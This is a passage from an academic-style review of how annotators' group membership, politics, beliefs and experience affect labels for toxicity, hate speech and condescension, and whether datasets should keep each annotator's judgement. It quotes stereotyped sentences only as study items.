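Their study measured toxicity, defined broadly enough to include stereotyping. The researchers took 2,520 statements from Toxigen, a dataset of sentences about minorities generated by a language model, and used Toxigen's own scores to balance toxic and harmless ones. Some are stereotypes with no insult, such as "All asians love kung fu movies." GPT-4o then wrote two Reddit-style threads around each statement, one hostile and one benign. In-group annotators checked whether the threads were realistic, and the researchers discarded about 15 per cent of them. This left 6,822 posts, of which 4,302 were statements in threads and 2,520 were statements alone.

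The researchers recruited 828 annotators in the United States through Prolific. The posts concerned eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Three in-group and three out-group annotators rated each post from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely toxic), and a score above 3 counted as toxic.

In-group and out-group labels differed on 27.5 per cent of posts. Suvarna and colleagues called these cases missed harm when only the in-group found the post toxic, and amplified harm when only the out-group did. If Asian annotators gave the kung fu sentence a 4 and the others gave it a 2, that would be missed harm.

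Amplified harm was more common overall, especially for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people, Jewish people and Black people. Missed harm was more common for posts about Asian people. For posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the two were about equally common. The threads reduced disagreement on posts about Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups, mostly because out-group annotators missed more harm.

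By the in-group's judgement, outsiders saw too much harm more often than too little, which is not what we would expect if they were oblivious. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become more sensitive about some groups and so overestimate the harm. Overcaution can also be patronising, for instance when an outsider decides that gay readers need protecting from a sentence they find harmless.

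Part of the 27.5 per cent must be noise. If 30 per cent of women would call a post toxic, two panels of three women, each deciding by majority, would reach different verdicts on it about a third of the time. Annotators in this study did not agree closely, with an alpha between 0.30 and 0.47 depending on the group. But noise alone should produce missed and amplified harm in about equal amounts. The imbalance for women, LGBTQ+ people and Asian people is therefore better evidence of a real difference than the total is. The evidence is weaker for the three groups where missed and amplified harm balanced.

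Suvarna and colleagues also trained the same small language model, with 8 billion parameters, on different sets of labels. They tested each version on 669 posts, with in-group labels as the answer key:

| Labels used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
| Out-group | 72.3% |
| Majority vote of both groups | 74.9% |
| In-group | 75.2% |

Training on in-group labels beat training on out-group labels by about three percentage points. It beat training on the merged labels by about two posts out of 669, which is too few to show that merging made the results worse. But half of every panel in this dataset was in-group, so the merged labels already gave in-group annotators far more influence than a randomly recruited panel would. The comparison also can't show that in-group labels are correct, because the researchers scored every version against them.

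Existing moderation tools did worse, with OpenAI's matching the in-group label on 63.6 per cent of the test posts and Perspective API on 58.6 per cent. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that too much reliance on out-group labels could be the cause. Their own results fit this explanation poorly, because the tools mainly missed toxic posts, while out-group annotators tended to see toxicity where the in-group saw none.

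### Guessing on others' behalf

All the annotators in this study rated how toxic, offensive or harmful they thought a comment was to a group such as the LGBTQ+ community. A lesbian annotator is judging the comment's effect on a community that includes her, while a straight annotator has to estimate how it would affect other people. If he gives it a 4, he may find it offensive himself, or he may see nothing wrong with it but expect gay readers to be hurt.

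The rates of missed and amplified harm therefore measure both how outsiders react and how well they guess. Some of the amplified harm may be caution, since an annotator who isn't sure what would hurt a stranger may prefer to rate too high. Goyal and colleagues avoided this problem by asking every pool whether a comment was likely to make people leave a discussion, without naming a group to speak for. Even the in-group annotators in the newer study had to generalise, since three Muslim annotators can't know how a sentence would strike every Muslim.

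Researchers can separate annotators' own reactions from their predictions about other people's by asking for both. Weerasooriya and colleagues did this in 2023, when they introduced the idea of vicarious offence. Their annotators said whether a text offended them, then predicted whether it would offend members of a group they didn't belong to. If one group could reliably predict another's answers, researchers would need fewer annotators from the second group.

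Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, analysed how Democrats, Republicans and Independents predicted one another's answers about 2,338 comments on YouTube videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. For each comment, the researchers compared one group's most common prediction with the other group's most common answer, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. Of all the pairings, agreement was highest when Independents predicted Republicans' answers (0.354) and lowest when Democrats predicted Republicans' answers (0.247).

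These figures are low partly because members of each party agreed so little about their own reactions, with an alpha between 0.14 and 0.21, that the predictors had no clear answer to predict.

Republicans agreed with one another slightly more when they predicted Democrats' reactions (0.164) than when they gave their own (0.139). The difference is small, but it shows why agreement among outsiders is poor evidence of accuracy, because they may all be relying on the same stereotype. Three young annotators might agree that a man of eighty would resent being called "young man" even though he actually enjoys the joke. But Pandita and colleagues measured offence across political lines, and people may be better or worse at predicting how a remark sounds to someone who is old or disabled.

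### The burden of reading it

If the people described decide the label, they have to read the material. Black annotators, for example, would spend their working hours reading often hostile comments about Black people, and a large dataset needs thousands of such judgements.

Researchers have tried to limit the harm to annotators. Goyal and colleagues told annotators that they had been assigned to a pool based on their identity, and gave them a chatroom where they could support one another. They also chose the comments so that no more than 30 per cent scored above 0.6 on Perspective API. Suvarna and colleagues warned annotators about the content, gave them a guide to mental health resources and paid at least 16 dollars an hour for sessions of about 25 minutes.

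The limit on Perspective scores protects annotators from open abuse but not from subtle cases. The "Jus' sayin'" comment, which every African American annotator called toxic, scored only 0.38, so it would have counted towards the 70 per cent presumed harmless. In a study of subtle dehumanisation, annotators could read one slight after another under such a limit while the researchers believed they had protected them.

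Supporters can reply that a bad filter exposes far more people to the same language, without pay or warning. This is a good reply as long as annotators know what they are agreeing to and can stop. It also helps to use their time sparingly. Goyal and colleagues recommend identity-based pools for comments that refer to an identity, which leaves everything else to other annotators. Predictions from outsiders would spare the people described altogether, but results from Pandita and colleagues suggest that these predictions aren't yet accurate enough to replace their own labels.

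### Who counts as a member

Both identity studies relied on what annotators said about themselves. Researchers could hardly demand proof of identity instead, for example by asking annotators to prove they are gay. But self-description is easy to get wrong or to fake, particularly if it gives access to paid work.

Identity categories can be too narrow or too broad even when everyone is honest. Goyal and colleagues recruited people who identified as African American, not simply as Black, because they wanted annotators likely to know African American English. A Black annotator whose parents came from Nigeria might not have qualified. Suvarna and colleagues' published annotator data lists the in-group for posts about Mexicans only as Latino or Hispanic, which could also describe a Cuban American.

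People who belong to two groups are even harder to place. Goyal and colleagues put each annotator in only one pool, so a Black lesbian's ratings counted as either African American or LGBTQ, not both. They also limited how many people belonging to two groups each pool could contain. Suvarna and colleagues listed the women who judged posts about women as White, Black or Asian, and none as Latina. Men made up 90 per cent of their annotators for posts about Jewish people. A Jewish woman might notice things in a sentence about Jewish mothers that those men would miss. But members of a group also often disagree for reasons unrelated to a second identity.

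Supporters could answer that rough categories are better than none, and that researchers can report who the annotators were so that others can judge. That works for groups researchers can reach. Suvarna and colleagues chose their eight groups partly because Prolific had enough members of each. The groups did not include disabled people or old people, although Phutane and colleagues (2025) have studied ableism separately. People in shelters, newly arrived refugees and care home residents are often condescended to, and few are likely to have an account on a platform for paid online tasks.

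For some people, recruitment can't solve the problem. A man with advanced dementia whose carers call him "good boy" may be unable to say how he takes it. A researcher could ask his wife, a nurse or someone in the early stages of the disease, but each would be guessing.

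## The case for keeping every annotator's judgement

Suppose a care worker tells a nursing home resident, "Let's get you into a nice clean top," and five residents judge the sentence. Three find it friendly and two find it condescending. A majority vote would label it friendly and drop the other two judgements from the data, even though all five annotators were residents. Perspectivists would keep all five. They think researchers should use individual judgements to train and test models, instead of merging them into one label.

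### Questions without one right answer

Most researchers who build datasets assume that each text has one correct label and that an annotator who gives a different one is mistaken. Aroyo and Welty (2015) called this a myth in *Truth Is a Lie*. They had asked crowd workers how medical sentences related two terms, such as a drug and a disease. One sentence was about people using DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were scarce in the Second World War. The workers disagreed about how it related antibiotics to typhus. It states no link between them, but a reader who stops to think may infer that antibiotics treat typhus, while a quicker reader would not.

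Aroyo and Welty also argued that detailed guidelines can raise agreement without improving the labels. One set told annotators to treat location as permanent, so they had to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington in a sentence about her going elsewhere to escape the city's chaos.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that differing views can't all be right. She thinks it makes sense to expect one answer to whether "learn" is a verb, but not to whether a comment is toxic or whether "I'm just mad at my agent" means yes or no in reply to "Everything ok?"

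A question can have a correct answer even when annotators disagree about it. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, cite a study with a disagreement rate of over 50 per cent in identifying Parkinson's disease, yet each patient either has the disease or doesn't. The case for keeping every judgement is stronger for condescension, which Wang and Potts described as depending partly on how the listener takes the remark. The care worker's sentence could therefore be condescending to one resident and not to another.

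### What merging loses

Suppose three annotators judge 100 sentences, and for every sentence two answer "not condescending" and one answers "condescending". The majority label is always "not condescending". The dissenting answers may come from all three annotators about equally often, or they may all come from the only disabled annotator. Nobody can tell which from the majority labels, or from soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each answer, because the share answering "condescending" is one in three for every sentence in both cases.

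*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) argues, for a similar reason, against testing models only on texts that annotators agree about. Models score better on these texts, but the scores don't show how the models handle difficult ones.

Small groups lose the most when judgements are merged into one label. Under majority vote, a view held by a tenth of annotators wins on about 3 in 100 random panels of three, but on only about 3 in 100,000 random panels of 15. Hiring more annotators reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but it also makes the smaller group more likely to be outvoted.

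In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) think researchers overlook this loss partly because "bias" has two meanings. If researchers treat the average answer as the truth, an annotator whose answers are far from it is statistically biased, but not necessarily prejudiced. That annotator may know more than the others about the people a text describes, in which case the average may reflect the others' prejudice.

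### Publishing labels and training on them

Perspectivists draw a weaker and a stronger conclusion from this argument. The weaker one is that researchers should publish each annotator's answers. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, point out that many researchers publish only merged labels, and others publish only the share of annotators who chose each answer. They want researchers to publish individual answers, preferably anonymous, along with annotators' backgrounds where researchers can share these responsibly. Anyone who uses the data can then decide whether and how to merge the answers. Plank would welcome individual labels even for a small part of a dataset.

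The strong claim is that developers should also train and test models on the separate judgements, for example by training a model to predict each annotator's answer. Cabitza and colleagues call this strong perspectivism. Their "weak perspectivism" is less demanding than publishing the separate judgements, because researchers should collect many judgements but may merge them. Even a meeting of experts that ends in one answer qualifies if everyone could express a view.

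Plank found that most papers introducing methods for learning from varied labels still tested those methods against a single label per text. Such a test would penalise a model for correctly predicting the two unhappy residents' answers whenever the other three had outvoted them.

### How well merged labels represent annotators

Prabhakaran and colleagues measured how closely merged labels matched each annotator's own answers. They used three datasets of human-written texts, none about subtle dehumanisation. One covered hate speech, another covered whether a text was positive or negative, and the third covered emotions, which they split into six tasks: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise.

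| Dataset | Texts | Annotators | Average judgements per text | Average judgements per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27,665 | 18 | 3.1 | 4,807 |
| Sentiment | 14,071 | 1,481 | 4.2 | 40 |
| Emotion | 58,011 | 82 | 3.6 | 2,576 |

For each annotator, the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa between that person's answers and the majority labels for the same texts. The majority labels for joy represented most annotators about equally well. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3, as did more than 450 of the 1,481 annotators for sentiment. If anything, these figures understate the disagreement, because each annotator's own vote helped decide the majority label.

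The result for disgust is more reliable than the one for sentiment. Sentiment annotators judged only about 40 texts each, so some would score low by chance. If every annotator had a true kappa of 0.4 and positive and negative texts were equally common, roughly a fifth would score below 0.3. Emotion annotators judged thousands of texts each, so chance can't explain their low scores. But a low kappa could come from either a minority view or a misunderstanding of the task.

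The researchers then compared social groups in the sentiment data. The average kappa was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, a statistically significant difference. Averages for moderates, conservatives and liberals ranged from 0.38 to 0.42. The differences between these political groups were not significant, nor were those between men and women.

The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen White annotator would match the merged labels better than a randomly chosen Black annotator about 55 per cent of the time. The significance test also needs checking, because its reported degrees of freedom imply 2,390 annotators, far more than the dataset has. Prabhakaran and colleagues also excluded groups with fewer than 50 members from the comparison, whose members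 included two Middle Eastern annotators and one non-binary annotator, although such small groups are the easiest to outvote.

### Why annotators disagree

Basile and colleagues trace disagreement to differences between annotators, features of the text, and the circumstances in which someone answers, including lapses of attention. Anyone deciding which judgements to keep needs to know whether a disagreement comes from carelessness, ambiguity, or a difference in values or experience.

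Annotators who click at random tend to agree with nobody, so Aroyo and Welty looked for workers who often differed from the crowd and had no like-minded colleagues. They first set aside the least clear sentences so that workers given a difficult batch would not look careless. They report that these measures were over 90 per cent effective at identifying poor workers in their medical task.

The method is riskier for condescension. The only wheelchair user in a pool may also agree with nobody, while someone who clicks "not condescending" every time will seem to agree with the others. Fleisig and colleagues suggest safer checks, such as including a few texts that nobody could reasonably disagree about, or asking annotators to judge the same text twice.

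When a text is ambiguous, annotators within every group disagree, and individuals may change their minds. This could happen with "Well done, you got the change right" if annotators don't know who said it to whom. Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) found in *Consistency is Key* that annotators contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. Some of that is probably carelessness, but people also change their answers when a text supports two readings. If the annotators settle on one answer once they learn who was speaking, the text was missing context.

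Disagreement is more regular when it comes from differences in values or experience. Members of one group agree with each other but disagree with another group, and they give the same answers when asked again. Basile and colleagues describe a measure of polarisation that compares agreement within groups with agreement between them. Polarisation would be high for the "Jus' sayin'" comment in Goyal and colleagues' study, because the African American and control annotators split completely over it.

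Only this third kind of disagreement, in which the same people keep reading sentences differently from everyone else, supports the strong claim. A merged label misrepresents these people each time, and only their separate answers can show the pattern. Researchers should remove careless answers, because a model trained on them learns mistakes. Plank would keep variation that comes from ambiguity, and developers need to know that a text is unclear, but a soft label can record this because it doesn't matter which annotators gave which answer.

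Real disagreements rarely have a single cause. A diner who doesn't use a wheelchair may see two meanings in a waiter's "And what would he like?", while a wheelchair user sees only one. Basile and colleagues describe a simulation in which the effects of ambiguity and of annotators' backgrounds could be told apart, but its designer had put both into the artificial data. Cabitza and colleagues list separating error from subjectivity as an open problem and ask when it is possible at all.

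### What researchers record about annotators

To find such patterns, researchers need relevant information about the annotators. Fleisig and colleagues support perspectivism but criticise its supporters for often assuming that demographic categories can explain disagreement. They note that annotators' social media use and opinions about online toxicity also help to predict how they label hate speech. They also describe Venezuelan workers whose image labels looked like errors because some Spanish words cover slightly different objects from their English translations. Asking about age or gender would not have revealed this.

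*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) lists 24 datasets with individual labels and details about the annotators. These details include gender or sex in 22 datasets and age in 20. Some researchers also asked about racial attitudes, moral values, personality or previous experience of online toxicity.

The list is of little use for studying subtle dehumanisation. None of the 24 datasets has condescension, paternalism or objectification as its stated task, and the closest deal with sexism, politeness and gender-based violence. Only one, on Indonesian hate speech and toxicity, records annotators' disability status, and none is listed as recording whether an annotator has been homeless or a refugee. Researchers could use many of the datasets to compare women's and men's judgements, but not to test whether people who have lived in a shelter read a charity appeal differently from its donors.

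Most of the datasets contain human-written text, but a few cover conversations with language models. Xu and Jurgens warn that disagreement in any of them may mix real differences of perspective with confusion and fatigue.

More detailed records could help, but they would make annotators easier to identify. "Deaf refugee, aged 71" might describe only one person on a platform. Xu and Jurgens add that group averages can mislead researchers about individuals, so a model that predicts a deaf annotator's answers from her deafness may be relying on a stereotype.

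### Prejudiced judgements

Suppose an annotator believes that people over eighty shouldn't make their own medical decisions. He reads "Mum is eighty-four, so we won't trouble her with the test results" and answers "not condescending". He has read it carefully, would give the same answer next week, and shares his views with many other annotators. These same reasons justify keeping a wheelchair user's dissent, so they also justify keeping his answer.

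Some versions of perspectivism can't deal with this case. Aroyo and Welty claim that, outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative and most closely related to agreement. If so, it is hard to see on what grounds anyone could call his judgement mistaken, and the judgement gains authority as more people share it. The same principle would count against an outvoted minority. Cabitza and colleagues say that everyone's judgement should ideally count equally even in merged labels, so his would count as much as an eighty-four-year-old patient's.

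One of the better perspectivist replies is that merging labels doesn't remove prejudice. A majority vote still counts the prejudiced annotator's answer, and if most annotators share his view, it becomes the label and the patient's objection disappears. If the individual labels are kept, other researchers can at least look for prejudice in them. Cabitza and colleagues cite work on hate speech that used such labels to detect bias in how annotators judged texts.

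Another reply is that keeping every judgement doesn't require weighting them all equally. Fleisig and colleagues describe practices ranging from "democratic", as when a community sets its own rules and everyone's view matters, to "expert-driven", as when people with medical training label medical data. They count lived experience as a form of expertise, so a developer could give more weight to older patients' judgements of remarks made to older patients. One way to do this is jury learning, which lets a developer choose whose predicted votes decide the answer.

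Fleisig and colleagues also want researchers to set limits on acceptable disagreement and state them before labelling begins. For example, annotators can reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". Fleisig and colleagues doubt that personalising a model for each user would remove the need for limits, because the model could reinforce the user's false beliefs. A filter that matched the annotator's views would also let through messages that his mother has to read.

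These replies are enough to defend the weak claim, since publishing a prejudiced answer doesn't endorse it. The strong claim also requires deciding whose judgements a model should learn from and which to exclude, and the labels alone can't justify that decision. A developer who rules out "not condescending" as an answer to the test results sentence has begun to write a standard. Fleisig and colleagues accept that someone has to make such decisions, and ask them to do so openly so that others can challenge the decisions.

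## How far group, politics and experience shift ratings

The choice between the three views depends partly on whether annotators' backgrounds change their ratings, and by how much. If disabled and non-disabled annotators gave much the same answers about condescension to disabled people, it would hardly matter which of them a researcher hired, and keeping every judgement would mostly preserve noise.

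Research on how annotators' group, politics and experience shift their ratings has mainly covered hate speech, toxicity and offensiveness in social media posts. One pair of datasets contains chatbot conversations instead. None of the studies below measured condescension.

### Beliefs, politics and race

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied who finds posts toxic and which beliefs might explain their ratings. In the first of two studies, 641 people in the United States rated 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts contained swear words, five were in African American English, and five expressed prejudice against Black people without slurs or swearing, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference." The last five are closer to subtle dehumanisation than most posts in hate speech datasets.

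The annotators then answered questions about their politics and attitudes. One set measured racist beliefs, meaning denial of racial inequality or resentment towards minorities. The table shows how the answers correlated with ratings of the five anti-Black posts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

| Annotators' characteristic | Correlation with offensiveness ratings | Correlation with racism ratings |
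|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Squaring the correlations shows that annotators' racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in their ratings of how racist these posts were, and their politics for about a fifth.

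Race mattered much less. Black annotators rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white annotators rated them 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black annotator would find the posts more offensive than a randomly chosen white annotator about 58 per cent of the time. Women and men differed by about as much.

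Sap and colleagues averaged each person's ratings over five posts, so the correlations would probably be weaker for a single post. The attitude questions also overlap with the posts. One post claims that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal, and somebody who agrees would score high for racist beliefs and see nothing racist in the post. Part of the correlation may therefore exist only because people rarely condemn opinions they hold. This still matters when choosing annotators, because a person who thinks old people can't cope with bad news will probably see nothing wrong with keeping test results from an eighty-four-year-old.

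The second study was more like ordinary dataset work. In it, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, and each post went to two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. This time, Sap and colleagues accounted for some annotators rating everything higher than others. Annotators with more racist beliefs still tended to rate anti-Black posts lower, but politics no longer had a significant effect on those ratings.

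Conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than other annotators did. Annotators' race made no detectable difference to ratings of these posts in either study, although the researchers had expected white annotators to rate them as more toxic. A researcher who recruited by race alone would have missed the characteristics that best predicted the ratings.

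### Separating the comment from the annotator

A high rating may come from a hateful comment or from an annotator who gives everything high ratings. Item response theory is a family of statistical models designed to separate these two causes. Education researchers use it in essay marking, where a grade depends on the essay, the question and the examiner's strictness.

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, applied it to the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which has about 50,000 comments from Reddit, YouTube and Twitter and about 10,000 annotators. For each comment, annotators answered ten questions, including how disrespectful, insulting, humiliating, violent and dehumanising it was. The model is:

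log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

On the left are the odds, on a logarithmic scale, that an annotator picks rating k instead of the one just below it. The terms on the right are:

- θₙ, how hateful comment n is
- δᵢ, how extreme question i is, so that "genocide" has a higher value than "disrespect"
- αⱼ, how reluctant annotator j is to give high ratings
- τₖ, how hard it is to reach rating k from the one below

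Suppose the four terms cancel out for some comment, so the annotator picks the higher of the two ratings half the time. If the annotator's reluctance falls by 0.35, the odds of picking the higher rating rise to e^0.35, or 1.42 to 1, and the annotator picks it about 59 per cent of the time.

The researchers estimated the reluctance of 4,276 annotators twice, once from comments about Black people and once from comments about white people. The median Black annotator's reluctance was 0.35 lower for comments about Black people than for comments about white people. The median white annotator's reluctance hardly differed, and was 0.03 higher for comments about Black people.

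These are medians, and individuals in both groups varied widely. When the researchers tested annotators individually, most showed no significant leaning, which is unsurprising because they had rated only about six of these comments each on average. Liberals were also more sensitive than conservatives to comments about Black people, and women were more sensitive to them than men. Income and education made no significant difference.

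The researchers then extended the model to eight racial groups. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators were significantly more likely to give high ratings to comments about their own group. Latino annotators were not, even though the corpus has many ratings from them.

None of this shows whether groups differ over dehumanisation in particular, because the main analyses pool the ten questions. Sachdeva and colleagues compared groups question by question for two comments, but showed results for only five questions, and dehumanisation wasn't one of them.

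One of the two comments claims that men have to be funny to attract women, while "Girls don't need to be funny to have sex." Women found it more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than men did, but both groups generally agreed that it wasn't hate speech. A dataset with only a yes-or-no question about hate speech would have recorded agreement. The researchers picked this comment as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often a hate speech label hides such differences.

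More recently, Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, studied which kinds of wording in the corpus go with high hate scores. They used 44,813 annotation records for comments about people of colour and converted each comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then tested whether the link between meaning and hate score differed between white annotators and annotators of colour.

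The link between meaning and scores differed by race, but only slightly. Meaning and race together explained about two thirds of the variation in scores. The racial difference in the link explained 1.9 per cent of the remaining variation, or less than 1 per cent of the total. Violent and openly racist wording seemed to influence white annotators' scores more, while wording that depends on context seemed to influence the scores of annotators of colour more.

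This would fit the idea that insiders notice subtler slights, but the evidence for it is weak. The kinds of wording changed considerably when Ostrowicki and Plisiecki used a different method to represent meaning. A bigger problem is that the hate score in Sachdeva and colleagues' model belongs to the comment (θₙ), after each annotator's reluctance has been separated out. If the data give everyone who rated a comment the same score, a racial difference can only reflect which comments each group rated.

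### Stereotypes and past harassment

Annotators' opinions of the people in a text may also affect their ratings. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (2023), Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues asked 857 American adults to picture a typical member of each of eight groups, including women, immigrants and Muslims. Participants rated this person's intelligence, as a measure of competence, and their friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness, as a measure of warmth. They then labelled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group, as hate speech or not. The researchers chose posts that trained annotators had disagreed about.

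People labelled more posts as hate speech when they considered the group more competent. Each extra point on the eight-point competence scale was associated with about 3 per cent more hate labels, so someone who gave the group the highest rating would apply roughly 23 per cent more than someone who gave it the lowest. Perceived warmth had no significant effect.

The result for competence is worrying for anyone labelling condescension, which often rests on the assumption that the other person isn't very capable. An annotator who shares that assumption may be the least likely to notice the condescension. But Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues asked about attacks on a group's dignity, so the effect could be larger or smaller for a remark such as "Well done, you got the change right."

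Past experience may also affect ratings. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar and colleagues collected ratings of more than 100,000 comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, and asked annotators whether they had been the target of toxic comments. Someone who has been abused online for years might recognise abuse sooner, or might have stopped noticing its milder forms.

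Two later analyses of these ratings found little sign that having been a target had a simple effect. In one, it mattered consistently only in combination with annotators' views on whether technology is good for society. In the other, former targets differed slightly from other annotators in how much they disagreed among themselves. That paper's main results list this difference as significant, but its full table does not.

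### Counting the same person many times

Other results on annotators' backgrounds are also mixed. Biester and colleagues (2022) compared women's and men's labels across several language tasks and, according to *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026), did not find the kind of differences that others report. Pei and Jurgens (2023) found that gender and age did affect ratings in POPQUORN, a dataset that includes 1,500 Reddit comments rated for offensiveness. Attempts to predict ratings from demographics have also had mixed results.

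Maurer and colleagues think part of the problem is how researchers analyse the ratings. Suppose ten older and ten younger annotators each rate 100 comments, and two of the older ones happen to find almost everything offensive, which raises the older group's average. An analysis that treats all 2,000 ratings as independent counts those two people's ratings as 200 separate pieces of evidence. The difference between old and young then looks well established, even though it might disappear with a different ten older people.

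The solution is a multilevel model, which has separate terms for each text and each annotator. In simplified form, the one that Maurer and colleagues used is:

yₙⱼ = β₀ + β₁Tₙ + β₂Aⱼ + β₃(A×A)ⱼ + β₄(T×A)ₙⱼ + uₙ + vⱼ + eₙⱼ

y is the rating that annotator j gives text n, and β₀ is the baseline rating. T stands for features of the text, such as how many hateful words it contains, and A for characteristics of the annotator, such as age. A×A covers pairs of characteristics, such as being both old and conservative. T×A covers text features that affect some annotators more than others. uₙ is how much higher or lower people rate this text than its features would predict, vⱼ is how much higher or lower this annotator rates texts in general, and e is whatever remains.

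The term vⱼ lets the model estimate how much annotators differ as individuals, so a group difference counts as firm only if it is large compared with that variation. Without vⱼ, two annotators who happen to be strict make their whole group look strict.

Maurer and colleagues repeated the POPQUORN analysis with and without the annotator term to show how much it matters. The table gives some of the differences from a reference group for race or age, in points on the five-point offensiveness scale. The standard error, in brackets, shows each figure's uncertainty. A difference usually needs to be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant.

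| Annotators | Without annotator term | With annotator term |
|---|---|---|
| Black or African American | 0.18 (0.04) | 0.19 (0.16) |
| Hispanic or Latino | −0.41 (0.08) | −0.40 (0.28) |
| Aged 25–29 | −0.30 (0.04) | −0.30 (0.16) |
| Aged 60–64 | 0.20 (0.05) | 0.19 (0.18) |

The differences barely changed, but the standard errors became about three and a half times as large. None of the group effects that were significant in the first analysis were significant in the second.

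This growth occurs because each annotator gives many ratings. Leaving out the annotator term makes standard errors for group differences too small by a factor of roughly √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of ratings per annotator and ρ is the share of the remaining variation that comes from stable differences between annotators. POPQUORN has 13,036 ratings from 262 annotators, or about 50 each, so a factor of about 3.6 implies that ρ is roughly a quarter. For comparing groups, the 13,036 ratings give about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

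The groups may still rate differently. An estimated difference of 0.19 with a standard error of 0.16 is compatible with no true difference, but also with one of half a point, which would be substantial on a five-point scale. Pei and Jurgens would have needed many more annotators, not more ratings from the same people, to distinguish between these possibilities.

### Which effects survived

Maurer and colleagues' main analysis was even more cautious. They tested hundreds of possible effects at once, 455 of them in POPQUORN alone. To avoid mistaking coincidences for findings, they used a statistical method that pulls small or uncertain effects towards zero and leaves large, well-supported ones mostly intact. They kept an effect only if the model's 90 per cent range for it excluded zero. This approach could easily miss a real but modest group difference.

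No annotator characteristic remained as a predictor on its own in POPQUORN or in a subset of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus with 3,556 comments and 1,385 annotators. Most of the predictors that remained in both datasets were features of the text, such as the number of words with negative associations.

Some combinations of factors did affect ratings. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones among strong conservatives, but higher ratings among strong liberals. An average over all older annotators would hide this difference.

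A combination can also survive by accident. Comments with a lot of slang, misspellings or non-Latin characters went to more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful. The researchers attribute this to how the data was collected.

The third dataset, D3CODE, has toxicity ratings from 4,309 annotators in several countries. Maurer and colleagues divided the annotators at random into two similar halves and analysed each half separately. The only annotator characteristic associated with ratings on its own in both halves was a moral attitude, namely how much importance people attach to protecting the vulnerable from harm. About 40 per cent of the effects found in both halves combined an annotator characteristic with particular kinds of wording. For instance, women may rate comments with slurs about prostitution as more toxic than men do.

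Only about half of the effects appeared in both sets of annotators, even though the two sets had similar backgrounds and rated the same comments under the same instructions. A team that found one of the other effects in a single dataset could not have known that it depended on who had signed up.

The fourth was Kumar and colleagues' dataset, from which the researchers analysed three separate subsets. Two characteristics remained in all three: whether the annotator was happy to see the comment online, and whether they thought someone should remove it. People who want a comment removed are likely to call it toxic too, so these answers nearly duplicate the toxicity rating and do little to explain why annotators differ.

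The pattern across the datasets makes sense given how the model works, because an annotator's general strictness affects all their ratings and is therefore hard to separate from the effect of belonging to a group. Strictness largely cancels out when researchers compare how the same person rates different kinds of text, and the estimated effects of combinations of text and annotator depend on this comparison.

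The own-group effect that Sachdeva and colleagues found is a combination of this kind, because they compared how the same annotators rated comments about Black and white people. Maurer and colleagues used the same corpus but could not have found the effect directly, because their text features counted words of various types and didn't record which group a comment was about. Their results therefore don't contradict Sachdeva and colleagues' finding.

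### Splits that averages hide

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, concluded that gender and race consistently explain polarisation among annotators. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier result, because they measured something different.

Polarisation here means that ratings of a text form two or more separate clusters. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos measure it from a bar chart of the ratings. If the ratings form a single cluster, the bars get steadily shorter on either side of the tallest bar. If there is a second cluster, some bar is taller than its neighbour nearer the tallest bar. The measure is the largest such rise divided by the height of the tallest bar, and runs from 0 to 1.

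Suppose 20 annotators rate a comment from 1 to 5, and ten choose 1, three choose 2, one chooses 3, five choose 4 and one chooses 5. In a histogram of these ratings, the bars fall from ten at 1 to one at 3, then rise by four to five at 4. Polarisation is that rise of four divided by the height of the tallest bar, ten, which gives 0.4.

In their own simulated example, women and men rate a misogynistic comment for toxicity. Polarisation is 0.62 across all raters, but only 0.10 among the women and 0.37 among the men, so most of the split is between women and men. The men also seem somewhat divided among themselves, perhaps because a subgroup of them reads the comment differently.

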